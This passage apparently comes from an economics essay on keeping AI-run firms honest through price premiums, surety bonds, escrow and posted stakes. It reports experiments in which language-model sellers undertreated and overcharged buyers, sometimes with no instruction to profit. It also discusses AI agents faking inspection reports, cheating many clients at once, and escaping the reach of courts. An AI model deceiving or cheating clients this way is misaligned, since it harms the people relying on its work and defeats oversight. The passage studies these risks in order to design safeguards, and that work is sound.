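| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | none | 84% |

Reputation brought in more buyers, and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but sellers were no less likely to undertreat. Buyers punished the cheating they noticed. After a seller solved their problem, 57% traded again in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment. But a buyer with a small problem couldn't tell whether the seller would have given the same cheap treatment for a big one.

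Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation had a large effect. Every buyer in those experiments needed the expensive version, so cheating always came to light. Comparing the two comes close to testing what happens when q falls, but sellers might also have responded to other differences in design. The students also knew when the game would end, and in most conditions the theory predicted that reputation would not matter.

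Under verifiability, only about 4% of sellers' price pairs had equal margins. The most popular pair was 6 and 8, which splits the gains equally if the seller is honest but gives the seller a reason to undertreat. Equal margins might not have solved the problem, because sellers who set them still gave the expensive treatment for up to 40% of small problems. Dulleck and colleagues think many sellers cared how their earnings compared with the buyer's. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, honest treatment of a small problem earns the buyer 6 points and the seller 2, while unnecessary expensive treatment earns each of them 2.

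Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggested that a driver could check a repair by inspecting the replaced part. After the experiment, Dulleck and colleagues concluded that such checks were almost no help.

The software enforced liability by making undertreatment impossible. A real patient has to find a lawyer and prove the case, so the 84% is an upper estimate of what liability law could achieve. Human sellers behaved better than the theory predicts. Even without safeguards, about a quarter of them gave every buyer the right treatment for all 16 rounds.

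In a field study of car repair cited by Dulleck and colleagues, Henry Schneider found that garages cheat in all three ways too. Some mechanics did unnecessary repairs, some missed urgent defects and some billed for parts they hadn't supplied. Undercover researchers took a test car to garages, posing either as one-time customers or as possible repeat customers. The prospect of repeat business didn't significantly improve the service. Rasch and Waibel, however, found from a German automobile association's tests that garages with little concern for reputation, or in financial trouble, had a stronger incentive to overcharge. Reputation may restrain some garages, especially those that expect to survive long enough to benefit from it.

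### Which AI-run services are credence goods

Whether a price premium could keep an AI-run organization honest depends mostly on what it sells. Customers of an AI-run shop can look at the goods before paying, and a company that hires an AI-run delivery firm knows whether the parcel arrived. Software is an experience good to the extent that its users can tell whether it works. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is closer to a search good, since the buyer can test it before paying.

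Advice, audits, security work and much research are credence goods. An investor who loses money on good advice looks much like one who loses money on bad advice. A research firm that reports finding no useful compounds may have tested thousands or none. If a security firm finds no flaws in a client's network, the network may be safe, or the firm may have hardly looked.

Suppose a flaw that the security firm missed has a one-in-ten chance each year of letting in an attacker, and investigators trace one such attack in ten to the firm's poor work. Then q is 0.01. If a proper inspection costs $10,000, a superficial one costs $6,000 and clients don't share information with each other, the firm would need to charge at least $30,000 to have a reason to be thorough. An AI-run firm might need to charge more, since a language model can write a convincing report at almost no cost without doing the inspection.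 If bad work cost nothing, the minimum price would be $60,000.

### Language models as expert sellers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the expert in a one-round version of the same market. When the buyers were also AI agents, all of them approached an expert if liability applied, and none did otherwise. They had good reason to be cautious, because with no safeguards, an expert instructed to maximize its own payoff always undertreated and overcharged, and an expert with no stated objective often cheated too.

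Erlei then let people buy from AI experts that were maximizing their owners' earnings. Without safeguards, 66% of buyers approached a human expert, while 44% to 50% approached an AI expert, depending on what data the model had received. Under liability, the shares were almost the same, at 77% to 78%. Without safeguards, the AI experts earned at least 60% more than the human ones despite having fewer customers, because they cheated more. A business would therefore have had a financial reason to choose an AI expert over a human one.

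One version of the model had been given data from human markets. Under verifiability, it set prices with equal margins, so its owner would earn the same profit from either treatment. About 67% of buyers approached it, roughly the same share as approached human experts. It then gave every buyer the cheap treatment, contrary to the assumption behind verifiability that experts will be honest when both treatments are equally profitable.

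Repeated dealings alone did little to discipline AI experts in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), which ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in each condition with GPT-5.1 agents as both buyers and sellers. Without safeguards, experts with no stated objective undertreated 99.8% of big problems when buyers couldn't recognize individual experts and 86.7% when they could. Experts instructed to maximize their own payoff undertreated 100% either way. Buyers who could recognize these self-interested experts earned a total of $55 per market, but would have earned about $102 by never trading.

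These AI buyers looked mainly at the price. A low price attracted them when it should have made them suspicious, which is almost the opposite of how Klein and Leffler's buyers respond. An expert that won any business served about three of the four buyers on average, roughly twice as many as in the human experiment, so underpricing rivals paid well.

The experts' instructions mattered much more than reputation. When Erlei and Meub told experts to care only about fairness, undertreatment fell to 1.7% in the market without safeguards or reputation. Erlei found that buyers benefit from such instructions if they can see them. In that study, human experts could delegate to an AI agent. When buyers could see the agent's objective, agents that aimed at the joint payoff drew customers away from selfish ones, and the market did better than one with only human experts. The improvement disappeared when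 the objectives were hidden. Buyers would also need assurance that the disclosed objective was the real one, which Erlei suggests may take regulation.

Both experiments are limited evidence about deployed systems. Each used a single model, in versions from October 2024 and November 2025, and told it to play a participant in a game and not to break character. A model told to maximize its payoff is following instructions when it does so. Cheating by models given no objective is more worrying, though a game in which every choice has a payoff may itself suggest that the aim is to earn as much as possible.

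### Raising the chance of discovery

Buyers who can't judge a job themselves may be able to hire someone who can. Suppose a client pays an independent expert $10 to recheck one job in ten, and the expert always detects bad work. This raises q from 0.01 to at least 0.1, so the lowest honest price falls from $30 to $12 or less. The checks add an average of $1 per job, so the client pays at most $13 in total. Checks like these work when the firm can't tell which jobs the expert will recheck and the work leaves traces that the expert can examine later. Automatic checks of an AI agent's logs could serve the same purpose, if the logs are reliable.

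But checking is often a credence good too, and the checker's customers may not want it done well. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* finds that in California's vehicle emission inspections, customers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. The prospect of repeat business therefore gave inspectors a reason to be lenient. An auditor whose client wants a clean report is in a similar position, so it matters whether the auditor is chosen by the people who rely on the audit or by the company being audited.

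A second opinion can reveal an unnecessary repair before the customer pays for it. It is most useful when the second expert doesn't sell repairs, since another garage might also recommend a new gearbox in order to sell one. A second AI agent built on the same model as the first may also repeat its mistakes. A second opinion obtained before the repair doesn't protect the customer from a garage that later bills for work it didn't do.

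Pooling customers' experiences can greatly raise q. Suppose a firm has 100 clients per period, each with a 1% chance of discovering that it cheated them, and all of them leave if any one does. A firm that cheats them all then has a 63% chance of losing them all, and the lowest price that keeps it honest falls from $30 to about $10.32. But clients must tell each other what they find, and companies that have suffered a security breach may be reluctant to do so. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested the value of online information in the market for computer repairs in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*. According to Erlei's summary, customers benefited from seller ratings but not from trying to diagnose the fault themselves.

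Some bad work eventually shows. The roofer whose mistakes are certain to show after twenty years needs a price of about $16.61, well below the $30 required when the chance of discovery is 1% each year. But *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that reputation rewards good work only after a lag, and so leaves quality below the level that fully informed buyers would get. Delayed outcomes also help only if people can trace them to the firm and the firm still has something to lose. An AI-run company may have nothing left to lose once Delaware's 24-month test is over.

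## Performance bonds, sureties and escrow

A company with no future business to lose can still lose a posted stake if the client discovers the bad work in time to claim it. Surety bonds and escrow are two ways to arrange such a stake.

### A surety bond from application to recovery

A performance bond involves three parties. The insurance broker HUB International describes them as the principal, who promises to do the work; the obligee, who benefits from the promise; and the surety, typically an insurance company, which guarantees to the obligee that the principal will perform.

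Suppose the purchasing firm wants the $50 million laboratory job and the client demands a bond for the full price. The client usually chooses the bond's wording, and the surety either accepts it or declines to issue the bond, according to Shahinian and Kantar's *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity*, a chapter in a manual for lawyers who handle bond claims. The surety first examines whether the firm can do the work, has enough capital and tends to keep its promises. It treats the application much as a bank treats a loan application, because it expects to lose nothing. A firm that would otherwise be turned down may win approval by posting collateral, according to Colonial Surety, a surety company.

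The training company Wall Street Prep puts the fee at 1% to 15% of the guaranteed amount, usually paid upfront. A $50 million bond would therefore cost $500,000 to $7.5 million. The fee itself does not deter cheating, since the firm pays it whether or not it later cheats.

The deterrent comes from the indemnity agreement, in which the firm promises to repay the surety's payouts and expenses. When a few people own the firm, they usually have to sign too, and so do their spouses, because owners often hold assets in a spouse's name. Limited liability then doesn't protect them from the surety. Delaware's draft would shield the owner of an AI-run company from most of its debts, but the owner could give up that protection by signing an indemnity agreement, which a surety would probably require.

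Now suppose the firm has delivered everything and the client has paid $45 million, keeping back $5 million until it has inspected the instruments. The client inspects them and finds that they are reconditioned. Under the American Institute of Architects' 2010 bond form, which is written for construction, the client first warns the firm and the surety that it may declare a default, and either the client or the surety can call a meeting. If this doesn't resolve the dispute, the client declares the default, ends the contract and agrees to put the unpaid $5 million toward finishing the job. The surety can then arrange for the firm to correct its work, hire others to do it, find a replacement contractor and cover the extra cost, or pay the client in cash. It can also deny the claim. Courts have often rejected claims under the 1984 version of the form when the client skipped the warning or the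 meeting.

If replacing the instruments costs $12 million, the client puts in the $5 million it still holds and the surety pays the other $7 million. The most the surety can owe, which lawyers call the penal sum, is $50 million here, but the client ordinarily receives only its loss.

The surety then seeks its $7 million from the firm and its owners. The surety can demand collateral as soon as someone makes a claim, before paying anything. If it settles a doubtful claim in good faith, the firm has to repay it even if the firm owed the client nothing. Shahinian and Kantar report that courts accept such terms because the surety risks its own money too, which gives it little reason to pay bad claims.

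This right to repayment is the main difference from insurance. An insured driver expects the insurer to bear the cost of a crash, whereas a firm that buys a bond pays for it and still bears the loss. The surety loses money only if the firm and its owners can't pay. General contractors sometimes buy subcontractor default insurance instead of requiring bonds, with a single policy covering all their subcontractors. The insurer vets the subcontractors less closely than a surety would and compensates the general contractor when one defaults, but the subcontractors don't post anything themselves.

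A bond can compensate the client without deterring the firm. If caught, the firm loses the unpaid $5 million and owes the surety $7 million, a total of $12 million against a gain of $10 million. But if the chance of punishment is one in four, the average loss is only $3 million. The bond makes it easier to collect, but the client still has to notice the swap and prove it. Even if half of all clients did both, the average loss would be $6 million, still less than the gain. The firm might also struggle to get another bond, which could cost it far more than the claim if its business depends on bonds.

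### Escrow and withheld payment

With escrow, the money is already in an account when a dispute begins. The client and the firm appoint an agent, such as a bank, and agree on what evidence the agent needs to release the money and who will receive it. For example, the firm might deposit $10 million. The agent returns it if an independent laboratory confirms that the instruments are new, and pays it to the client if the laboratory finds that they are not. If the parties dispute the evidence, the agent normally keeps the money until they agree or until a court or arbitrator decides. The client can also put the purchase price in escrow, so that the firm knows the money exists.

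Unlike an insurer, an escrow agent takes on no risk and never pays out more than it holds, so it doesn't need to investigate the firm's finances or character. A new AI-run company can therefore use escrow if it has cash but no record a surety would trust. But the company can't use the cash while it is in escrow. If it could earn 10% elsewhere and the account pays 4%, a $10 million deposit costs it $600,000 a year. Escrow works best when the agent can check the release condition without judging the work. For simple conditions, software can hold and release the money.

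A client that keeps back part of the price until completion, money that builders call retainage, needs no third party. The client already has the $5 million, so it doesn't have to make a claim, but an honest firm that it refuses to pay has to go to court. If the client goes bankrupt, the firm may never get the money. The client has no insurer to cover any loss beyond the $5 million. Clients who also have a bond often ask for the surety's consent before releasing retainage, presumably because whatever they still hold reduces what the surety would have to pay.

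### A bond repaid at retirement

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied the idea of a posted stake to police officers and inspectors, who can profit by taking bribes. Suppose an inspector could take a $10,000 bribe, with a one-in-four chance of losing her job for it. By the basic condition, she needs $40,000 at stake. The government could create that stake by paying her much more than she could earn elsewhere, but that is expensive.

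Becker and Stigler propose recovering the cost of higher pay through an entrance fee. The inspector pays $40,000 when she takes the job. Each year she receives the interest, $2,000 at 5%, on top of ordinary pay. She gets the $40,000 back when she retires honorably and forfeits it if the government dismisses her for corruption. The extra pay costs taxpayers nothing, because it is interest on her own money. The bond also deters her from corruption in her last week, when she has almost no future salary to lose.

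Klein and Leffler's firms can't recover what they spend on signs and carpets. The refund in Becker and Stigler's scheme makes it cheaper, but it also tempts the government to cheat, as a franchisor is tempted when it can keep a franchisee's fixtures. The government could save $40,000 by inventing a charge against an honest inspector shortly before she retires.

### Hostages

Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* shows how hard it is to secure a deal with a cash deposit without tempting the holder to keep it. Suppose a buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels of rice in a month at $10 a bushel. If he leaves a deposit to guarantee that he will accept delivery, the seller may keep it and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller leaves a deposit instead, the buyer may keep it and refuse the rice. Friedman's answer is for the buyer to leave something that he values but the seller can't use, such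 as his eldest son.

Oliver Williamson worked out the economics of such hostages in a 1983 article and developed the analysis further in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985). A hostage is worth h to whoever posts it and αh to the holder, where α lies between 0 and 1. Cash has an α of 1. When α is 0, the holder gains nothing by seizing the hostage, but the poster still loses h. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because the holder has less reason to keep her. A company might similarly pledge its trade name, if the name is worth little to anyone else.

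But a hostage that is useless to the holder can't compensate the holder for a loss. In Williamson's model, a manufacturer has to buy special equipment before it knows whether its customer will go through with an order. Say the equipment costs $8 per unit and making the unit costs another $40. The customer can resell the unit for between $0 and $100, with every price equally likely, and can cancel the order once it learns the price. If the manufacturer charges just enough to break even on average, Williamson's equations give these results.

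| What the customer forfeits by canceling | Price of the unit | Chance of delivery | Customer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | 40% | $8 |
| $8 in cash | $48 | 60% | $10 |
| Something worth $8 to the customer and nothing to the manufacturer | about $55 | 53% | about $6 |

With the cash deposit, the customer cancels only when the unit would resell for less than the $40 it costs to make, which is when production would be wasteful. The customer does worse with the useless hostage than with no hostage, because in almost half of all cases it loses something of value that nobody receives.

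Those cancellations involve no wrongdoing, since they follow from falling prices. An honest firm should almost never forfeit a stake posted against fraud, so it matters much less that a forfeited stake would be wasted. A low α also helps protect the firm against false seizure. The advantage shrinks if clients often blame honest firms for bad luck.

Williamson is cautious about cash deposits even where the arithmetic supports them. The manufacturer could provoke a cancellation by doing the bare minimum the contract requires. It could claim to have spent $8 on equipment after spending $3, then contrive to keep the deposit. It could also use the deposit as leverage whenever the parties had to negotiate over something the contract didn't cover. He suggests arbitration, or having both sides put assets at risk.

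The holder of a hostage may also overestimate what it is worth to the person who gave it, and a holder who has no use for the hostage gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Friedman gives an example from the English civil war of the twelfth century. King Stephen gave John Marshal three days before he had to surrender Newbury Castle, and took John's son William as a guarantee. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, and Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it.

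### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, asked why so few workers post bonds. In their simplest model, a worker who gains 1 by shirking and has a probability p of being caught will work if the bond is at least 1/p, which is the basic condition again. A larger bond costs the employer nothing, so employers should demand large bonds and spend nothing on catching shirkers. But about 7% of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and companies check every expense claim instead of checking a few and punishing cheats severely.

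Dickens and colleagues find that lack of cash, the most obvious explanation, does not fully account for how rarely workers post bonds. Most workers have some savings that an employer could take as a bond, and an employer could also pay new workers nothing at first. Few employers do either.

Workers may also fear that the employer will accuse them falsely and keep the bond. Giving forfeited money to charity, as baseball teams do with players' fines, doesn't remove the danger, because the employer can still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the worker accepts lower pay. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this fear explains the typical case. Large firms with reputations to protect should find it easier to obtain bonds, and so should be able to pay less than small firms, but they pay more.

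Another obstacle is that American and English courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that sets damages far above the loss. The $40 million stake that would deter the purchasing firm therefore looks like a penalty beside the client's $12 million loss. Employers can get around the rule by firing people, since courts don't usually treat dismissal as a penalty, even if the worker loses far more in seniority pay than the employer lost. But Dickens and colleagues found few labor cases about penalties, and they would expect many if the rule often constrained employers.

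Legislatures can make exceptions. Shahinian and Kantar describe bid bonds, which guarantee that the winning bidder for a job will sign the contract. When a statute sets the amount a bidder forfeits on a public job, courts typically enforce the full sum, whatever the actual loss. A regulator that wanted to require a stake larger than the harm would probably need similar statutory authority.

Dickens and colleagues suspect that morale matters most. Managers hesitate to impose a punishment that exceeds the offense, and honest workers take a demand for a bond as a sign that the employer distrusts them. Dickens and colleagues support this with personnel textbooks and everyday observation but don't measure it. If they are right, bonds should be more common where loyalty matters less. Car and bicycle rental companies do take deposits, and construction clients require bonds from contractors.

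Carmichael, and later Murphy and Topel, objected to theories of this kind, arguing that if a job pays more than a worker could earn elsewhere, the employer should charge for it, much as Becker and Stigler's inspector pays to enter. Dickens and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would rule out queues for jobs under minimum wage laws, which do exist. Charging for jobs may also make recruitment harder and lead workers who feel exploited to do less. In a survey Dickens and colleagues cite, a substantial majority thought it unfair to auction a job. This answer is reasonable for employees but weaker for companies, which routinely pay to get business.

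### Who should receive the forfeited money

Who receives a forfeited deposit affects how hard people look for cheating and how often they allege it falsely. If the client receives the purchasing firm's $40 million deposit, it has a strong reason to inspect the instruments. But if a default caused the client a $12 million loss, it would come out $28 million ahead, so it might hope for a default or provoke one. Paying the client only for its actual loss would reduce that temptation, but it would also weaken the deterrent.

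If forfeited deposits go to the state, the client can't profit from a false claim but has less reason to investigate or report a real breach. If the agency that decides on forfeitures keeps the proceeds, the agency instead has an incentive to seize deposits wrongly.

A verifier who earns a share has a reason to investigate. Becker and Stigler favored a similar arrangement, in which enforcers would become victims' partners in claiming compensation. To discourage false accusations, an enforcer who lost a case would pay the defendant's legal expenses. But enforcers who earn money from each detection lose income when people stop cheating, and *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* argues that they may therefore avoid monitoring intensively. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, William Landes and Richard Posner's reply to Becker and Stigler, concludes that private enforcement is clearly better than public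 enforcement in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed.

Destroying forfeited money means that nobody profits from a forfeiture, but it also leaves the client uncompensated and wastes the money when a forfeiture is mistaken. Whoever can order the destruction can still demand favors for not ordering it, as with forfeits that go to charity.

These incentives do less damage if the person who decides on forfeiture has no interest in the outcome. A contract could require that the client receive only its proven loss from the deposit, that the rest go to the state, and that an inspector be paid the same fee whatever the finding. The client would still have a reason to report a swap, but a false report could bring it at most $12 million instead of $40 million. That is still enough to motivate a lie, so neither the client nor the firm should be able to hire, reward or dismiss the inspector.

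## How large the stake must be

The purchasing firm that could make $10 million by relabeling old instruments needed $40 million at stake, because only one swap in four led to punishment. That calculation largely leaves out delay, and it assumes that nobody punishes an honest firm and that a firm caught cheating keeps the $10 million. Accounting for delay or dropping either assumption changes the stake the firm needs.

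### Delay, mistakes and confiscation

Suppose the client takes T years to discover the swap and the firm's deposit earns no interest. Because a later loss deters less, the stake must be (1 + r)^T times as large. At 5% interest, a two-year delay raises it from $40 million to $44.1 million, and a ten-year delay raises it to about $65.2 million. If the account pays 5% and the interest stays in it, $40 million is still enough, because the deposit grows as fast as the required stake. If the firm collects the interest every year, as Becker and Stigler's inspector does, the client can seize only the original sum, so the firm has to post more at the start.

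A posted stake, like a price premium, deters less if honest firms sometimes lose it by mistake. If they lose it with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)S ≥ g. When f is 5%, the stake has to be $50 million, and an honest firm loses an average of $2.5 million per job. When f is 15%, the stake has to be $100 million, and an honest firm loses an average of $15 million per job, which is more than a firm could gain by cheating. Most honest firms would turn down a job on those terms.

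Letting a guilty firm off weakens deterrence as much as punishing an innocent one. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) describes a model in which investigators examine a firm with probability p, wrongly clear it with probability a if it is guilty and wrongly condemn it with probability c if it is honest. The firm stays honest if p(1 − a − c)S ≥ g, where S is the stake it loses if condemned and g is its gain from cheating. A regulator that makes cheating easier to prove therefore gains no deterrence if c rises by as much as a falls.

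If a court takes back the $10 million as well as the stake, the condition is q(S + g) ≥ g, and a stake of $30 million is enough. Confiscation alone would not deter the firm, since it would still keep the money three times out of four. Confiscation reduces the required stake proportionally less when cheating is harder to detect. If q is 1%, the required stake falls only from $1 billion to $990 million.

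| What the calculation allows for | Smallest stake that deters | With g = $10 million and q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither delay, mistakes nor confiscation | g/q | $40 million |
| Two-year delay at 5% | (1 + r)^T g/q | $44.1 million |
| Honest firms punished 5% of the time | g/(q − f) | $50 million |
| Gain confiscated on detection | g(1 − q)/q | $30 million |
| Delay, mistakes and confiscation together | [(1 + r)^T − q]g/(q − f) | about $42.6 million |

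### One deposit behind many promises

These adjustments are small compared with the error of sizing a bond for one client when it backs promises to many. Suppose a firm could gain $50,000 by cheating a client, who has a 5% chance of catching it. A $1 million bond is just large enough to make the firm's expected loss equal its gain. But if the firm cheats 1,000 such clients at once, it gains $50 million, and comes out $49 million ahead even if it is certain to lose the bond.

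Cheating more clients makes discovery more likely. If each client independently has a 5% chance of noticing, and one discovery leads investigators to all the other cases, the required stake grows as follows.

| Clients cheated at once | Gain | Chance that at least one notices | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 5% | $1 million |
| 10 | $500,000 | 40% | about $1.25 million |
| 100 | $5 million | 99.4% | about $5.03 million |
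| 1,000 | $50 million | almost certain | $50 million |

The firm therefore doesn't need $1 million for every client, or $1 billion in total, as long as the clients' chances of noticing misconduct are independent. If they all rely on the same auditor, who has a 5% chance of noticing anything, the firm does need $1 billion.

The amount forfeited should also depend on how many clients the firm cheated. If it loses the full $50 million for cheating one client, it has nothing more to lose by cheating the other 999. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this in their survey as marginal deterrence, which means penalizing worse offenses more heavily to give an offender a reason to stop. They warn that penalties for small offenses may then be too low to prevent them. The amounts in the table avoid this problem because the average penalty equals the gain at every scale, but to set them a regulator would need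 to know how the chance of discovery changes with scale.

American freight brokers, who hire truckers for companies with goods to ship, must each maintain $75,000 of security. All the truckers a broker fails to pay claim against that same $75,000, as Holland & Knight's *FMCSA Issues Final Rule on Financial Security Requirements* (2023) explains. A broker that owes 100 truckers $7,500 each owes $750,000, ten times its security. Truckers share the security in proportion to their claims and often receive "pennies on the dollar", according to 10-4 Magazine. When the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) revised the rules, truckers said $75,000 was too low and small brokers said it was too high. The agency replied that Congress had set the figure, Heavy Duty Trucking reports.

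The revised rules require FMCSA to suspend a broker whose available security falls below $75,000. FMCSA's *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility; Extension of Compliance Date* (2024) set the compliance date at January 16, 2026. Suspension can stop a broker from running up new debts after its first defaults, but it protects truckers much less when a broker stops paying all of them in the same week.

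#### Deposits that overlap

Some blockchain projects deliberately reuse deposits. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions maintained by many independent operators, called validators. In some systems, validators post deposits, which the software takes if they break certain rules. Under an arrangement called restaking, a validator pledges the same deposit to several services. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) shows that this is unsafe when validators can gain more in total from the services they corrupt than they forfeit in deposits. In one of its examples, three validators corrupt four services, gain 4 units and lose 3.

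Checking the stake behind one service at a time can be misleading. Durvasula and Roughgarden describe three services, each worth 1 unit to an attacker, and three validators who have each deposited 1 unit. Two validators guard each service, so each service has 2 units of deposits behind it and appears safe. If all three validators attacked all three services, they would gain 3 units and lose 3. But if a software fault destroys one validator's deposit, the other two can corrupt all three services, gaining 3 units and losing only 2.

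A margin limits this danger. If every group able to carry out an attack has deposits at least 10% larger than its gain from the attack, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all deposits can't lead to a total loss of more than 1.1%. The result assumes that the gain from each attack is known, and Durvasula and Roughgarden acknowledge that estimating it in practice is an open problem. It also assumes that attackers always lose their deposits.

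Attackers can also arrange to lose only part of a deposit, as *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) points out. Suppose an operator has deposited 90 units but needs only 30 to control a service. It can split the deposit between two names, attack with the 30 under one and keep the 60 under the other. A company could similarly divide a $40 million deposit among ten subsidiaries and cheat through one of them. The whole deposit is at risk only if the rules treat everything under common control as one organization.

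#### Software that acts everywhere at once

A human consultancy would find it hard to cheat 1,000 clients in one afternoon, because it would need the help of many employees, any of whom might refuse or report it. A firm run by AI systems could give every copy of an agent the same instruction, and the copies could carry it out within minutes, before any client noticed. A bond sized for one job at a time is therefore more likely to be too small for an AI-run firm.

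Insurers worry about the same pattern in accidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure further up the supply chain that caused a thousand losses at once. Many apparently separate firms may also depend on the same few AI providers. Widespread use of similar models can lead to correlated losses, according to a study for the European Systemic Risk Board cited in Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. If a fault in one model led a hundred firms to cheat, each firm's bond might be large enough for its own clients, but a surety that had issued all hundred bonds might be unable to pay.

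### When a firm cannot pay

A large penalty may put little at stake if the party facing it can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes firms and people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Raising the liability to $1 million would have no further effect.

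In Shavell's analysis, the firm may take too little care, and it may also do too much of the risky activity or engage in it when it shouldn't at all. For a driver, care is how cautiously she drives each mile, and activity is how many miles she drives.

Suppose a company with $60 million in assets is deciding whether to run a chemical plant that would earn it $5 million a year. Each year the plant would have a 2% chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm. A safety system costing $1 million a year would reduce the chance to 1%. The system would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year, so the company should install it if it runs the plant. But even with the system, accidents would do an average of $10 million of harm a year, twice what the plant earns, so the company shouldn't run the plant.

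The company has only $60 million to lose. The safety system costs $1 million but would reduce the company's average loss by just $600,000, so the company doesn't install it. Without the system, its average loss is $1.2 million, so it runs the plant and expects to keep $3.8 million. It would take a stake of $100 million to make the company install the system and $400 million to make it close the plant.

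Other liability rules can correct the lack of care with a smaller stake. The example assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Installing the system then saves the company the whole $1.2 million instead of half, so it installs the system even with only $60 million to lose. Shavell found that negligence has this advantage more generally for firms with limited assets, but he assumed that care takes effort, not money. When care costs money, spending on it leaves less for victims to collect, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that firms then take more care under strict liability.

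An inspector could also penalize the company for lacking the safety system before any accident happened. If the inspector was certain to notice, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough. Polinsky and Shavell's survey recommends this approach for parties with limited assets, because the penalty for a dangerous act can be much smaller than the penalty for the harm it occasionally causes. But a company that has installed the system still expects to make $3.4 million a year from the plant, so it keeps the plant running. Shavell made the same criticism of safety regulation, since firms that follow the rules don't pay for the harm that remains. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets can improve their decisions about both safety and whether to operate, but may keep out firms that ought to operate (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*).

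### Sizing to harm or to gain

The basic condition divides the firm's gain by the chance of punishment, q. Economists who study fines usually divide the victim's harm, h, instead, which sets the fine at h/q. If the client loses $12 million when the firm swaps the instruments, the fine is $48 million. Both amounts deter the swap, but a penalty based on gain is meant to stop the act altogether, while one based on harm makes the firm bear the cost of the act and then lets it choose.

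The choice between basing the stake on the gain and basing it on the harm matters when the gain exceeds the harm. If the client would lose only $6 million, a stake based on harm would be $24 million, and the firm would still swap the instruments. This can be a good outcome for pollution or accidents, because stopping every harmful activity would cost more than the harm. It is harder to defend for a broken promise, because if reconditioned instruments saved the firm more than they cost the client, the firm could have proposed them and shared the saving.

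When harm is much larger than gain, a penalty based on harm leaves more room for error than one based on gain. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) give the example of a court that estimates a $1,000 gain at $950. If the penalty equals that estimate, the offender still gains $50 by going ahead, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. If the penalty were based on harm, the court could underestimate the harm by a large amount and still deter the offender.

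They also calculated the effect for a million people, each with a possible gain and a possible harm of between $1 and $100. When people knew the court's errors in advance and no error exceeded $1, total gains minus total harms fell 32% below the best possible level under penalties based on gain, and less than 1% below it under penalties based on harm. Even when courts could misjudge the harm by up to $25, the shortfall under penalties based on harm was only 4%.

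The 32% loss comes from setting the penalty equal to the estimated gain, so that any underestimate makes the act profitable. Polinsky and Shavell suggest adding a margin when large penalties are expensive to impose. A regulator that thinks the purchasing firm could gain $9.5 million would ask for $38 million, which is too little if the true gain is $10 million. If it allowed for a gain of $11 million, it would ask for $44 million and deter the swap.

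It is therefore better to base the stake on harm when an activity is sometimes worth its risks and the firm can afford the stake. For conduct that is never acceptable, such as fraud, a stake equal to the firm's gain plus a margin makes more sense, particularly when the firm could not cover the harm. A company that could save $1 million by skipping a safety test might cause $10 billion of harm. No deposit it could afford would compensate the victims, but one far smaller than the harm might still persuade it to run the test.

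### The most a stake can deter

No stake deters a firm if g/q exceeds everything the firm could post. With $10 million to gain and a 1% chance of punishment, the purchasing firm would need to post $1 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the problem of catching wrongdoers from that of wrongdoers who can't pay. A bigger stake can make up for a low chance of detection but not for a lack of money, and a low chance of detection can raise the required stake beyond what a firm has. A firm that could easily pay for its client's $12 million loss may be unable to post $1 billion.

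By the same condition, a firm with S at stake has a reason to stay honest only if cheating would gain it no more than qS. If the purchasing firm can post only $20 million and q is 0.25, the client should limit what the firm could gain from any one swap to $5 million. The client could split the $50 million job into two $25 million orders and finish inspecting the first before placing the second.

A stake also fails if defecting would leave no one able to collect it. An officer who seizes control of the government doesn't have to worry about losing his pension. A firm that stole enough might move beyond the reach of any court, and one that gained control of the bank holding its deposit could take the deposit back.

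Suppose such an attempt succeeds with probability s, and the firm then keeps both the gain g and its stake S. If the attempt fails, the firm gains nothing and always loses S. The firm can't expect to profit from the attempt if (1 − s)S ≥ sg, or S ≥ sg/(1 − s). With an even chance of success, the stake has to be at least equal to the gain. At 90% it has to be at least nine times the gain, and at 99% at least 99 times. If success is certain, no stake is large enough, and the only protection is to make the attempt impossible or less likely to succeed.

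## What mandatory bonding achieves and what it costs

A stake large enough to deter cheating may be more than some honest firms can afford. The best field evidence on this trade-off comes from Texas, which extended its bond requirement to all oil and gas producers in 2002.

### The Texas rule

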